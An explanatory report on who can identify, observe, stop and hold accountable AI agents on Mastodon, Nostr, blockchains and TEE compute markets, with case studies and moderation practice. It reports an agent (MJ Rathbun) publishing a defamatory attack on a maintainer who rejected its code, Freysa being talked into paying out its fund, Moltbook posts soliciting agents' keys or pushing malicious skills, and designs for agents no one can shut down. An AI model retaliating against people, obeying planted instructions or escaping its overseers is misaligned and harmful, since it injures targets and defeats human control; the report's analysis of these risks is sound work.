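# Accountability for autonomous AI agents on decentralized and federated networks

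## What are AI agents on decentralized networks, and what does accountability require?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan and act, for example by publishing posts, calling online services or signing payments. Most agents run on computers and accounts that belong to a few companies, which can suspend them. But since about 2024, developers have also placed agents on decentralized networks, where no single company controls all the parts. An agent may post through one of many small social servers, keep its own money on a blockchain, or run on a computer whose owner doesn't know what the program is doing. When such an agent misleads people or loses their money, it may be unclear whose agent it is, and the person behind it may be unable to switch it off.

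### Agents, harnesses and operators

Definitions of an agent depend on what it can do without supervision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, gives a technical definition based on properties that include planning independently and operating without step-by-step human control. Meeting that definition does not make an agent a legal person, and no agent currently is one. Nobody can sue or fine an agent, so a human or a company has to bear any debt it causes.

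An AI agent might post investment tips on a social network and trade the tokens it writes about (tradable units on a blockchain). Its language model only produces text. The rest of the agent is the harness, the software around the model. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) names four necessary parts. A loop gives the model the latest prices and replies, carries out the action the model selects, and returns the result for the next round. Tools connect the model to outside systems, with one tool publishing posts and another signing trades. Context management determines which earlier posts and trades go back into the model's limited input. The fourth part is controls, such as a spending cap, which ordinary code enforces whatever text the model produces.

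The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent; some writers say "deployer" or "principal". The operator matters more here than the company that trained the model, because the harness has the most influence on what an agent does, and anyone can reconfigure an open-source harness within hours. The operator also decides how much freedom the agent has. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without human approval, from action space, which is the set of tools and systems it can reach. A tip-posting agent that has a large wallet but needs approval for each trade has a wide action space and little autonomy.

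### Who can delete an account or halt a program?

We can sort these networks by who can delete an account on them and who can halt a program. These are often different people. An agent's social account is on the network, but its harness usually runs on another computer, so if a moderator deletes the account, the harness keeps running and can open another. On ordinary cloud hosting, at least two parties can halt the program. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) points to the agent's owner, who can end it at any moment, and the model provider, which can ban the customer account the agent uses to reach the model.

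A federated network consists of many independently run servers that exchange messages under a shared protocol. The best-known example is the fediverse, where Mastodon and other social servers exchange posts through the ActivityPub protocol. Each account lives on one server, and that server's administrators can remove it. When they suspend a Mastodon account, its profile and posts disappear from public view immediately, and the server deletes the data after 30 days unless they reinstate the account. On both Mastodon and Takahē, another fediverse server program, administrators elsewhere can act only on the copy their own server holds. Other servers can also defederate, meaning they stop exchanging content with the account's whole server. According to Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals*, the moderators of mastodon.social may do this when the other server is itself the source of the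 problem.

**Peer-to-peer networks.** Here users' own machines pass messages to one another, and no server owns the account. An account is a pair of keys, two long numbers with a mathematical link. The holder signs each post with the private key, which stays secret; anyone can check the signature with the public key, which doubles as the account's name. Secure Scuttlebutt is a network of this type. Nostr is not strictly peer-to-peer, since its posts travel through servers known as relays, but it gives the same answer to the test. A relay's owner can refuse posts from an account, yet under the design in *nostr*, the protocol's original description, the account keeps its identity and followers and can publish through other relays. Nobody can delete it. The program behind the account is another matter, because whoever controls the computer it runs on can halt it. (Bluesky falls between the fediverse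 and these networks: its AT Protocol separates identity, data hosting, display and moderation.)

**Blockchains.** A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, its nodes, copy and extend under common rules, so that no node can rewrite an entry alone. Accounts are again key pairs, and a wallet is the software or device that manages the keys. A company holds the private key to a custodial wallet and can block the customer, whereas with self-custody the user holds the key, so no intermediary can move or block the funds. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that the nodes execute. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) notes that a smart contract's author can change or halt it only if the original code provides for that.

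Payments on a blockchain are also final, which is one reason Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, see a new kind of risk in agents with wallets. They acknowledge that some control remains, since exchanges that swap tokens for ordinary money often have to verify their customers' identities, and issuers of stablecoins, tokens whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar, can freeze those tokens.

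An agent's model and harness have to run on an ordinary computer rather than on the blockchain itself. Every validating node repeats every computation on the blockchain, so running a language model there would take far too much computation. Two technologies reduce the control that the computer's owner has over the agent.

The first is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to read or change. A TEE also provides remote attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that particular code is running inside it. An agent can generate and seal its private keys there so that even the person who deployed it cannot extract them (*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, 2026). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that TEEs guard against hostile software but not against someone with physical access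 to the hardware, and that a flaw known as ÆPIC Leak let even software-only attackers extract secrets and forge attestations. A TEE also cannot ensure that the machine stays switched on. Attestation ties a result to a piece of code, but a person who has never seen that code learns only that it ran unaltered.

The second is the decentralized compute market. On Akash or io.net, anyone can rent out processors or hire them. A protocol matches the two sides, and buyers pay in tokens. This suits an agent that has a wallet but no legal identity to show a bank. The agent still needs sellers, though, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) lists model access, computing and storage among the things it would have to buy from services that accept cryptocurrency.

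How independently an agent acts is a poor guide to how hard it is to stop. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong compare two agents with identical logic. One runs autonomously on a central cloud server, but the cloud provider can shut it down. The other runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on hardware from a compute market, and they argue that there may be no single party who can shut it down.

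### Four requirements

Holding someone to account for an agent requires four things. People must be able to identify a person or organisation behind the agent, observe what it does, and stop it. Someone must also answer for it, by explaining what happened or compensating those harmed.

A partial success on one of these can look like more than it is. A public key proves that the same sender wrote a thousand posts but doesn't reveal who the sender is. Observing an agent's actions can also leave the people affected without an answer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes an operator who has a complete technical log of an agent's actions, while the person the agent harmed has received no notice, has no reference number for the action and doesn't know how to get it corrected.

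*Law at the Speed of AI* reports two models from the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh for who should be accountable for an agent's actions. One ties each agent to a legally responsible human. The other makes the agent a legal person with its own assets, from which a court could order payment. Hadfield and Koh observe that the systems for identifying and registering agents do not yet exist.

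*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) gives a similar list. It argues that all existing AI regulation presupposes four conditions: an identifiable agent (here a person or organisation), detectable behaviour, an authority with jurisdiction, and responsiveness, which means both that the person can comply and that compliance changes what the system does. It helps to distinguish stopping an AI agent from answering for the harm it causes, because either can happen without the other. An operator can compensate victims of a program that nobody can halt, and a server administrator can remove an agent's account without anyone compensating its victims.

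### One agent in three places

Suppose the tip-posting agent buys a thinly traded token, recommends it to its followers, and sells once their purchases have raised the price. The followers lose money. The operator may have asked for this, or may have told the agent only to make a profit, and the model devised the scheme itself. Marino and Juels imagine a more serious version, in which an agent told to grow its holdings launches a pyramid scheme. Their example is hypothetical, but agents with wallets and social accounts already exist.

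In the first placement, the agent posts from an account on a Mastodon server. Its harness runs on a rented cloud server and calls a commercial model, and it trades through an exchange that holds the keys. Each of these businesses or volunteers has some information about who runs the agent. The Mastodon administrator has a confirmed e-mail address, the cloud company has billing details, and the exchange may have a copy of a passport. Each can also cut off the service it provides.

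In the second case, the agent posts under a key on a peer-to-peer network or on Nostr. The operator runs the harness and an openly downloadable model on a home computer, and keeps the wallet's private key there too. The posts are public, and anyone who works out which blockchain address belongs to the agent can also see its trades. The operator can stop the agent by shutting down the computer. Outsiders don't know who the operator is, but a relay that charges for publication or asks for a phone number may have information that helps identify them, and so may an exchange if the operator converts the profits into ordinary money.

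The third placement puts the harness and the model inside a TEE on a machine rented from a decentralized compute market. The agent generated its own keys there and pays the rent from its own wallet. The machine's owner can still end that copy by switching the machine off, but cannot see what the program does. If the harness can make backups and hire another machine, the agent may resume elsewhere, though it is disputed whether any agent is truly unstoppable. The operator cannot access the wallet, so a court order to the operator cannot release the money that could compensate the followers, even though that money may be visible on the blockchain.

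| | Mastodon account, cloud server | Key on a peer-to-peer network, home computer | TEE with its own wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify someone | Mastodon administrator, cloud company and exchange, from their records | Perhaps a relay or an exchange | Perhaps nobody, unless the first payments left a trail |
| Observe behaviour | Anyone for posts; the exchange for trades; the operator for instructions | Anyone for posts and, with the address, trades; the operator for instructions | Anyone for posts and, with the address, trades; nobody for the program's internal workings |
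| Stop the agent | Administrator (account); cloud company, model company or operator (program); exchange (funds) | The operator; relays can only refuse posts | The machine's owner, for that machine; the operator only if the harness includes a switch |
| Explain or pay | The operator | The operator, if anyone finds them | The operator, if known, but not from the agent's wallet |

### The accountability gap and the incapacitation gap

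Hu and Rong name two ways accountability can fail. An accountability gap exists when nobody can identify a person or organisation that answers for the agent. An incapacitation gap exists when the responsible person is known, but acting against them does not stop the agent. The term "incapacitation" comes from criminal justice, where it means preventing an offender from doing further harm, typically by imprisonment.

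Either gap can occur without the other. An anonymous operator running an agent on a home computer creates only an accountability gap, because the agent would stop once the police found the right house. If a developer launches the TEE version under their own name, with no off switch in the harness, a court can fine or jail the developer, but the agent will go on trading. If the same developer were anonymous, both gaps would be present. The agent on Mastodon, with truthful customer records behind it, has neither.

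Hu and Rong's real-world example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide who paid whom. A Dutch court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024, but the contracts kept running.

Both gaps differ from the older "responsibility gap" in philosophy, where the people involved are known but blaming them seems unfair because they did not foresee or control what a machine did. The operator on Mastodon might plead that, but there would still be someone to question and perhaps to bill. Three months earlier, in *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong had used "accountability gap" more loosely, for responsibility that spreads across designers, infrastructure providers and others until none of them clearly bears it. The later sense is easier to test, since it depends only on whether anyone can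 find a person who answers.

Hu and Rong hold that either the accountability gap or the incapacitation gap is enough to defeat any rule that works by addressing a responsible person. That is too strong for the accountability gap, because one withdrawal through an exchange that checks passports may expose an operator who has been anonymous for years. The incapacitation gap is more durable, but it limits only what can be achieved through the person responsible. An agent that its operator cannot stop may still depend on a host, an exchange or a stablecoin issuer that can refuse to serve it. Hu and Rong themselves report that sanctions sharply reduced the volume of transactions through Tornado Cash because intermediaries complied, even though the contracts stayed intact.

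## Which agents already run there, and how independent are they?

Developers have launched thousands of agents that hold wallets, post on social networks or do both, and often advertise these agents as independent of any human. Hu and colleagues put the combined market value of the tokens tied to such agents at $10 billion in December 2024. But for most of these agents, outsiders cannot tell whether a program or a person makes the decisions. Where details are available, they usually show that people could intervene.

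### Truth Terminal, Freysa and Spore.fun

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist and AI researcher, started as performance art. It debuted on Twitter in June 2024, and Hu and colleagues describe it as managing its account and a crypto wallet by itself. Its provocative, absurdist posts drew a large audience, and it asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Supporters then launched a token called GOAT, which reached a speculative peak value of $1 billion, according to Hu and Rong.

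None of that is evidence that Truth Terminal ran itself. Twitter, now X, belongs to one company, which could have suspended the account at any time. The wallet is harder to judge. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, a survey of AI investment projects, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) classed Truth Terminal as an agent that gives investment advice rather than one that trades with pooled money. They found posts describing its trades but no public address to check them against, although they attributed a treasury to it for a separate financial analysis. They put the money it managed in November 2025 at $17,485.

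Anonymous developers launched the agent Freysa as a game in November 2024. They gave it a prize fund in cryptocurrency and an instruction never to release the money. Anyone could pay a rising fee to send the agent a message and try to persuade it to release the fund. After 481 failed attempts, a player convinced the model that its function for paying out money was for receiving it, and the agent transferred the whole fund, about $47,000. Nobody approved the payment, but the developers had written the instruction, the payout function and the rules of the game, and an outsider's message led the agent to make the transfer.

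Marvin Tong of Phala Network, which offers computing inside TEEs, developed Spore.fun, where agents compete and reproduce. Each agent starts by issuing a token. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could produce two new agents once its token's fully diluted valuation (the price multiplied by the full planned supply) reached a threshold, then set at $500,000. Agents that performed badly would drop out.

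Hu and Rong claim that even the person who deploys a Spore.fun agent cannot unilaterally control or terminate it. They also wrote the 2025 case study of Spore.fun that later authors cite, so it is not an independent check on the claim. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), which draws on the case study, describes agents whose success depends on markets, online attention and dealings with humans and other agents rather than on a predefined benchmark. This suggests that no one plans which agents succeed, but it is not evidence about whether someone could switch an agent off.

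The rules also let holders of a parent agent's token vote on proposals that determine the characteristics and purpose of its children. Buyers of the token decide, in effect, whether the parent can reproduce at all. The agents work through social media platforms, which can suspend their accounts, and run in the cloud of Phala, the network Tong comes from. The claim may well be true of a lone deployer who has no access to the agent's keys, but the word "unilaterally" leaves open whether Tong, Phala and the owners of the machines could stop an agent by acting together.

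All three agents had some connection to money, and companies that sell "agentic wallets" often claim that such a connection makes an agent autonomous. Allen and colleagues list this idea among the field's misconceptions in their survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group. They distinguish two meanings of the word. "Intelligence autonomy" is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of fixed rules, and current agents have a good deal of it. "Execution autonomy" is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which is what people mean when they call a smart contract autonomous.

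A wallet provides neither of these. It lets the tip-posting agent buy a token without a human approving each purchase, which Allen and colleagues call automation, but the operator can still shut down the model or the server. Automated payment also doesn't require a blockchain, since programs can send payments through conventional financial companies. The survey disputes the inference that an agent with a wallet is beyond control, though it acknowledges that blockchain payments are harder to censor and work the same way for agents and humans. Elsewhere it lists unstoppable agents among the dangers that deserve research.

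### Who makes the trades?

Agents that invest in decentralized finance (DeFi), meaning trading and lending through smart contracts, offer a broader test than a few famous agents. There are many of them, and blockchains record their transactions. Yu and colleagues began with 1,900 AI-tagged crypto projects whose tokens had a recorded market value and 182 projects that had raised venture capital. They removed those that mainly supplied infrastructure, such as computing or data, which left 1,035 investment projects. They picked ten for close study, favouring large projects and a mix of strategies, so the ten are not a representative sample.

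Of the ten, only Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena actively traded with pooled funds. Two others placed money in passive strategies such as interest-earning deposits. The remaining five gave investment advice or simulated trades.

Even for the active traders, Yu and colleagues could not establish that an AI agent was doing the trading. A blockchain transaction looks the same whether the agent's software signed it automatically or a staff member signed it by hand. Reading the open-source code of ElizaOS, one of the two main toolkits for building these agents, doesn't settle the matter either, because ElizaOS can trade only if the developer adds an optional plugin, and outsiders cannot inspect which plugins a particular agent uses.

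In interviews, the people who build the toolkits made modest claims about them. The ElizaOS team said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The team behind Virtuals Protocol, a platform on which developers had launched over 17,000 agents by September 2025, said that most were basic connections to other services and that few executed anything advanced. Two interviews are limited evidence about thousands of agents, but both teams had a commercial reason to say the opposite. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm that also had little to gain from an unflattering result.

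Yu and colleagues examined 11 projects on the Solana blockchain, each with a treasury (the project's own pool of investments) and a token that the public could buy. At the end of February 2026, the 925,323 wallets that had held these tokens were down $191.7 million in total, while the treasuries were up $34.3 million. Token holders can lose money while a treasury gains because the treasury holds a basket of other tokens, and no reliable mechanism passes its gains on to people who hold the project's own token.

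The total hides very different outcomes, as the results for five of the projects show:

| Project | Wallets | Average result | Median result | Wallets in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | 323,320 | −$14 | −$3.93 | 26.1% |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$84 | −$0.01 | 35.8% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$38 | −$0.19 | 23.7% |
| Big PharmAI | 27,104 | −$874 | −$1.85 | 26.7% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$16,614 | −$29.69 | 6.2% |

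Aiccelerate DAO has barely 1% of the wallets but accounts for about $166 million of the net loss, based on multiplying the averages by the number of wallets. For each of the 11 tokens, the median holder lost less than $30, and usually far less. But large sums can move between holders even when the net loss is small. The top 1% of profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) took 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion. That implies total gains of about $2.2 billion, and total losses of about $2.4 billion across the 575,246 wallets that lost money.

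These figures are rough estimates. Yu and colleagues worked from daily balances, not individual trades, so they count tokens received as gifts or moved from another wallet as purchases. One person can also own many wallets. The paper gives the peak of holders' combined gains as $2.4 billion in some places and $3.85 billion in another. It also covers only one boom and bust, in which the agents' tokens fell 93% on average from their highs, while Solana's own currency fell 54% from peak to trough.

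Investors have lost enough money to want an explanation, and the projects' operators are easier to identify than the marketing suggests. Identifiable teams or DAOs operate all ten of the projects in the close study. (A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that manages money and votes through a blockchain.) A disappointed investor in Eliza therefore has someone to question, although the blockchain can't show whether the operator or the software chose the trades.

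### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and soon attracted much more attention than the trading agents. It looks like Reddit, with thousands of boards where agents post, comment and vote. One company runs the site, so it is not a federated network, but many private operators run the agents on their own machines. The company can therefore remove any account, but not the program behind it.

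The largest measurement of harm there comes from 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*. Its researchers collected 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts, published between 28 January and 13 February 2026, and had a language model sort them. It marked 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious:

- Manipulative posts, such as those using false authority or urgency to push readers, made up 12.88%.
- Toxic posts, meaning insults and harassment, made up 3.7%.
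- Malicious posts, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords, made up 1.48%.
- The model flagged another 0.22% without assigning a category.

Manipulation, the category that contributes most, is also the least certain. When the researchers checked about 400 posts by hand, they disagreed with the model most often about this category, and they warn that it may be too broad. The malicious posts are better established, because a security specialist reviewed the 3,378 posts that the model had flagged as malicious. Some asked other agents for their secret access keys. Others offered a seemingly helpful "skill" that, once installed, would run a stranger's commands on the operator's computer. 10a Labs did not measure how many agents obeyed, so the study shows that agents were exposed to these instructions but not how much damage resulted.

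The posts also don't show what agents do when left to themselves. Operators write the configuration files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and 10a Labs compares the result to a programmable persona. People can also post directly through an agent's account by getting past the test meant to keep humans out. On 31 January, before that test existed, two accounts that probably belonged to one operator published 7,179 spam posts, almost 5,000 of them within one minute. That is equal to about a sixth of everything the study flagged. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* described a huge amount of Moltbook's content as clearly human activity pretending to be interesting AI behaviour.

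Whether an agent wrote a post makes little difference to the person it harmed, but it matters for finding the cause. One person with a script can make a population of agents look hostile, and a moderator who concludes that the agents have turned against humans will look for the wrong remedy.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The most closely documented case of an agent harming a particular person began on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. The maintainers had adopted a rule that a human who understands the code must vouch for every contribution. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change, and Shambaugh rejected it under that rule.

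The agent then researched him and published an angry post of about 1,100 words on its own website. He wrote in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the post accused him of prejudice, ego and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. He worried less about human readers, who could look up what had happened, than about a future employer's AI system finding and repeating the post.

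The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free harness that people install on their own computers. Shambaugh argued that no central actor could shut such agents down, because they use a mix of commercial and open models and the software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal machines. At first nobody knew whose agent it was. It kept submitting code to other projects and posting on its blog.

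Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub to find out whether a person had been typing. In *Forensics and More Fallout*, a later post in the series, he reported that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that a program was running, but its operator could still have sent a message telling it to retaliate.

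The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymous, and called the project a social experiment, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reported. Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward* relays the operator's account. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched among models from several companies so that no one company saw everything the agent did. The operator supervised it mostly through messages of five to ten words, and when it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the complaints came in, the operator told the agent that it "should act more professional".

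The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but no order to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent may have written some of the lines itself, since it was invited to revise the file. The operator could not say when the line about not standing down had appeared.

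Shambaugh acknowledges that all of this rests on the word of someone whose claims nobody can verify. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an AI. He is well informed, but he was also the target of the attack. 404 Media was more cautious and wrote of an "alleged AI agent".

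Later events qualify Shambaugh's earlier claim that no central actor could intervene. GitHub hosted both the agent's account and its website, and Shambaugh had to ask the company not to delete the account, so that a public record would survive. He also asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive. The operator had left it running for six days after the attack and never explained why. The operator could have stopped the agent at any time, but for most of that period Shambaugh had no way to reach them. He had found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. As far as is publicly known, nobody has taken responsibility for the post under their own name.

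### Unsupervised, anonymous or unstoppable

An agent on a decentralized or federated network can act without supervision, have an unknown operator, or be impossible to stop. It can have any one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own evidence, though people who write about such agents tend to conflate them.

An agent acts without supervision when no human approves its individual actions. Freysa paid out its prize this way, and MJ Rathbun probably published its attack this way too. Proving that an agent acted unsupervised requires a record of what its operator told it and when, which neither a blockchain nor a page of public posts contains. Even a complete record would not show how hard the agent is to stop.

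An anonymous operator is no sign that an agent is especially independent, since even a simple spam script can have an anonymous owner. Whether an operator can be identified depends on what records exist and who can obtain them. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous while using ordinary commercial services, any of which might have held identifying details. Spore.fun has a named developer, but its agents supposedly escape their deployers' control.

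An agent is unstoppable only if no one it depends on can stop it, including the suppliers of its computer, model and accounts. Among the agents described here, only Spore.fun's come with a claim that anyone is unable to stop them, and that claim covers only the deployer. Shambaugh's remark about the missing central actor is accurate for OpenClaw agents as a population, since no one can switch off programs on hundreds of thousands of private computers at once. However, each computer's owner can still stop the agent on it.

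## How do Mastodon and other fediverse servers handle AI agents?

Fediverse administrators handle AI agents with the tools they already use against spammers and abusive people. Moderators can hide an account, remove it from their own server, or block the whole server it comes from, but nobody can remove an agent from the entire network. Rules on whether agents are allowed differ from server to server, and many of the people who enforce them are volunteers.

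### A report against the tip-posting agent

Suppose the tip-posting agent has an account on one Mastodon server, and a follower who lost money on its advice has an account on another. The follower selects the posts with the advice and files a report, which goes to the moderators of the follower's own server. Because the agent's account is on a different server, Mastodon also offers to send an anonymized copy to the moderators there. If the follower declines, the moderators of the agent's server may never learn of the complaint.

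The follower's moderators can limit the account, which hides its posts from people on their server who don't already follow it. This makes it harder for the agent to find new readers but does little to protect existing followers, who still receive the posts and are the most likely to buy its tokens. If the moderators suspend the account instead, their server removes its copy of the profile and posts and cuts the agent off from all its followers there. The suspension doesn't change what readers on other servers see.

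Moderators on the home server have more power, because the account can reach the network only through that server. Once they suspend the account, it can't post to anyone. Their server also notifies the others, which are supposed to delete their copies of its posts, though each uses its own software to do so. But the home moderators may not act, whether because they permit automated accounts, regard the posts as ordinary speculation, or don't read reports often.

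That leaves the follower's moderators to act against the agent's home server instead of the agent itself. They can limit every account on that server at once, or they can defederate by blocking its domain (its internet address), which stops follows and direct messages as well as posts. These measures protect only the users of the server that applies them. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a server cannot control what another server allows, even when the two are connected.

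When many servers block another server, they can isolate it almost completely without shutting it down. In November 2026 the FBI seized the domain of a server that ran Mastodon's software and hosted explicit, potentially illegal material. Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS), a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, reported in its *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026) that 92.6% of the services it monitors were blocking that domain. Most people on the fediverse could no longer see the server, but it kept its domain until the FBI acted. The percentage counts services regardless of size, and IFTAS publishes blocklists, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

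The tip-posting agent would probably not stay isolated for as long, because its harness keeps running after a suspension and can apply for an account elsewhere.

### The automated-account flag

Mastodon account holders can tick a box labelled "This is an automated account", which adds a badge to the profile. Other servers receive this setting with the rest of the profile. The operator usually ticks the box, but an agent with permission to edit its own profile can also turn the setting on or off.

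Mastodon does not check whether accounts use its automated-account flag accurately. The flag is good evidence that an account is automated, since few people would claim to be a bot, but its absence is not evidence that a person runs the account. Moderators can look for signs of undeclared automation, though they often can't be sure. A program that posts the weather every hour also gets the same badge as an agent that chooses which tokens to recommend and then trades them. The flag doesn't identify the operator, so it helps people recognize an agent but not find who is responsible for it.

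### Two servers' rules

In December 2025 the server datasci.social set conditions for automated accounts after a few newcomers had posted too often. *Clarifying the spam rule* (2025) required such accounts to ask the moderators for permission, tick the automated-account box, and post no more than once a day unless the moderators allowed more. The conditions were meant to keep automated posts from filling the local feed and to save resources.

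For the tip-posting agent, the permission requirement would matter most. It lets moderators ask what the agent is for and whom to contact if it goes wrong, though the answers are only useful if the applicant tells the truth. The posting limit helps reduce clutter, but even one tip a day can move the price of a thinly traded token.

Eight months later, on 30 August 2026, Szell (2026) announced a stricter rule for the server, "Only human users", because attempted sign-ups by AI bots had risen by more than 1,000% in the preceding weeks. "They won't care, but it's now explicit," Szell wrote. The announcement did not explain what would happen to automated accounts that already had permission. The explicit rule lets moderators remove a bot without first having to show that it posted spam.

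Mastodon's developers run mastodon.social themselves, along with a second server, mastodon.online. New terms of service took effect on both on 31 August 2026. Kollmann (2026), in *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers*, says that they define users' responsibilities, account management and acceptable use, and that they apply only to people registered on those two servers. An earlier version from 2025 had left some users unsure whether it covered the whole network. The company replied that it has neither the means nor the wish to write rules for servers it doesn't control. It planned to add detailed service rules in December 2026, including how to report illegal content and how to appeal. (European law on online platforms prompted part of this work.)

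The announcement does not mention AI. The evidence that mastodon.social excludes agents comes from an undated blog post, *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account*. Its author, Andy, claims to be an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. The text reads as if an agent wrote it, but a person could have. The post quotes the reason given for the suspension: "mastodon.social does not host generative AI accounts." Andy had flagged the account as automated. In one of the posts the moderators cited, Andy explained that it kept memory files and took direction from an operator.

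If the quotation is accurate, mastodon.social's position is simpler than datasci.social's old rule because it applies however well an agent behaves, so the server doesn't have to investigate whether tips are honest or who profits from them. But agents that identify themselves are the easiest to catch, and an operator who hears of Andy's case may leave the flag off next time. A ban on all agents thus weakens the incentive to use the flag. Servers that admit declared agents preserve that incentive, but they have to supervise those agents.

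Andy concludes more optimistically that an agent turned away from one server can find others that welcome it, but the post's details only modestly support this. The post says that Andy had accounts on seven other servers and that most of them were fine with its presence, but only the account on toot.wales is listed as working. On three servers the agent got stuck at a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block programs, and on the other three it could not log in. Those six servers may not have made any decision about AI. Andy notes that human help would have been enough to get past the CAPTCHAs, so they are a weak barrier to an agent whose operator is willing to spend a minute solving one.

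### The sign-up problem

Many small servers require applicants to write a sentence or two about themselves, which a moderator reads before opening the account. This helps keep the community focused on its subject, and for years it also kept spammers out, because writing a suitable answer for each small server took more effort than the advertising was worth.

Language models removed most of that effort. In 2025 a server for about six hundred queer leather enthusiasts received an application that named specific interests and stressed consent. The moderator thought it sounded slightly machine-written, but so did some applications from real members, and approved it. A few hours later the account was advertising a report on graphene batteries. Other servers had received applications equally well tailored to their communities, including one that mentioned a love of experimental art. Administrators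 spotted the campaign largely because the accounts all used the same name. Nobody proved that a program had sent the applications, although writing them by hand would hardly have been worth a person's time.

The problem had spread by the following summer. Connected Places, a newsletter about decentralized social networks, titled its 25 June 2026 issue "LLMs Join The Fediverse". Its social media account, fediversereport, posted that AI bots were "overwhelming the signup application process" and asked how people could build a community if they couldn't tell a language model from a human.

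If moderators rejected every doubtful application, they would turn away real people. Some people use a language model to correct their grammar, especially when writing in a second language, and others write blandly without any help. A two-sentence application is too short to distinguish them reliably from bots.

The volume of applications makes the errors worse. Suppose a server that used to receive 10 applications a week, all from people, now also receives 100 from bots. A moderator who judges nine out of ten correctly in each group would admit nine people and ten bots and turn one person away, so most of the new members would be bots. Stricter judgement would keep out more bots but also reject more people. A rejected bot can try again within seconds, whereas a rejected person may have been looking for one of the few places where they can talk openly.

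Other entry requirements have a similar drawback. People who replied to fediversereport suggested a web of trust, in which existing members vouch for new ones, but this would exclude people who know nobody on the server. One person predicted that users who had resisted identity checks for age would end up campaigning for them to prove humanity. Those checks would exclude people who have reason to hide their names. CoSocial.ca charges its members $50 a year. The fee makes mass registration expensive and may leave a record of who is behind an account, but some people can't afford it.

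In September 2026 somebody began creating accounts in bulk on many servers. IFTAS's *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026) reported that the attacker changed approach several times within days and quickly got past each countermeasure. One administrator first required manual approval for any username containing "bp" and rejected dozens of applications, then set up a filter in front of the server that blocked 59 more attempts in about eight hours. The filter looked for the name of a common software library in incoming requests, so it would fail as soon as the attacker changed that name.

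IFTAS lists the attack under "GenAI Agentic bulk account creation", but the public evidence does not fully support that label. An ordinary script could have sent such requests, with a person revising it whenever the servers adapted. The difference matters because a program that adjusts its own tactics may continue without anyone supervising it.

IFTAS asked administrators to discuss defences privately, in case the attacker was following the conversation. This was sensible, but it favoured administrators with good contacts, and a newcomer running a server alone might not know whom to ask. Changes to the shared software reach more servers, though each server still has to install the new version. The second release candidate of Mastodon 5.0, a near-final test version from November 2026, replaces one of the ways apps could register accounts. Attackers had recently exploited the old method, and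 few apps used it, according to AlternativeTo's *Mastodon 5.0 RC2 updates registration, feeds and federation* (2026).

### Shared blocklists

Administrators also share blocklists, which are published lists of servers to block that others can copy or import. Zhang and colleagues gathered the blocked domains and stated reasons from the public pages of Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. They also compared five widely used shared blocklists and four tools for finding or applying them. They then interviewed 12 Mastodon moderators from seven countries, who tried a prototype for managing blocklists.

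The lists differ in their aims, their criteria for listing a server, and how openly their maintainers explain decisions. Some include a server only when many other servers have already blocked it, while others go by the severity of the offence or the maintainer's judgement. An administrator who imports a list therefore adopts someone else's standard, sometimes without being able to see what it is.

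The moderators disagreed about how much to rely on such lists. Some wanted to block dangerous servers before their own members encountered them, while others waited for a problem to occur or worried about blocking harmless servers by mistake. They asked for tools that would let them filter a list by category and severity, see the reason for each entry, and vote on entries together. The study's twelve interviews can show the range of opinion but not how common each view is, and they were about servers in general, not AI agents.

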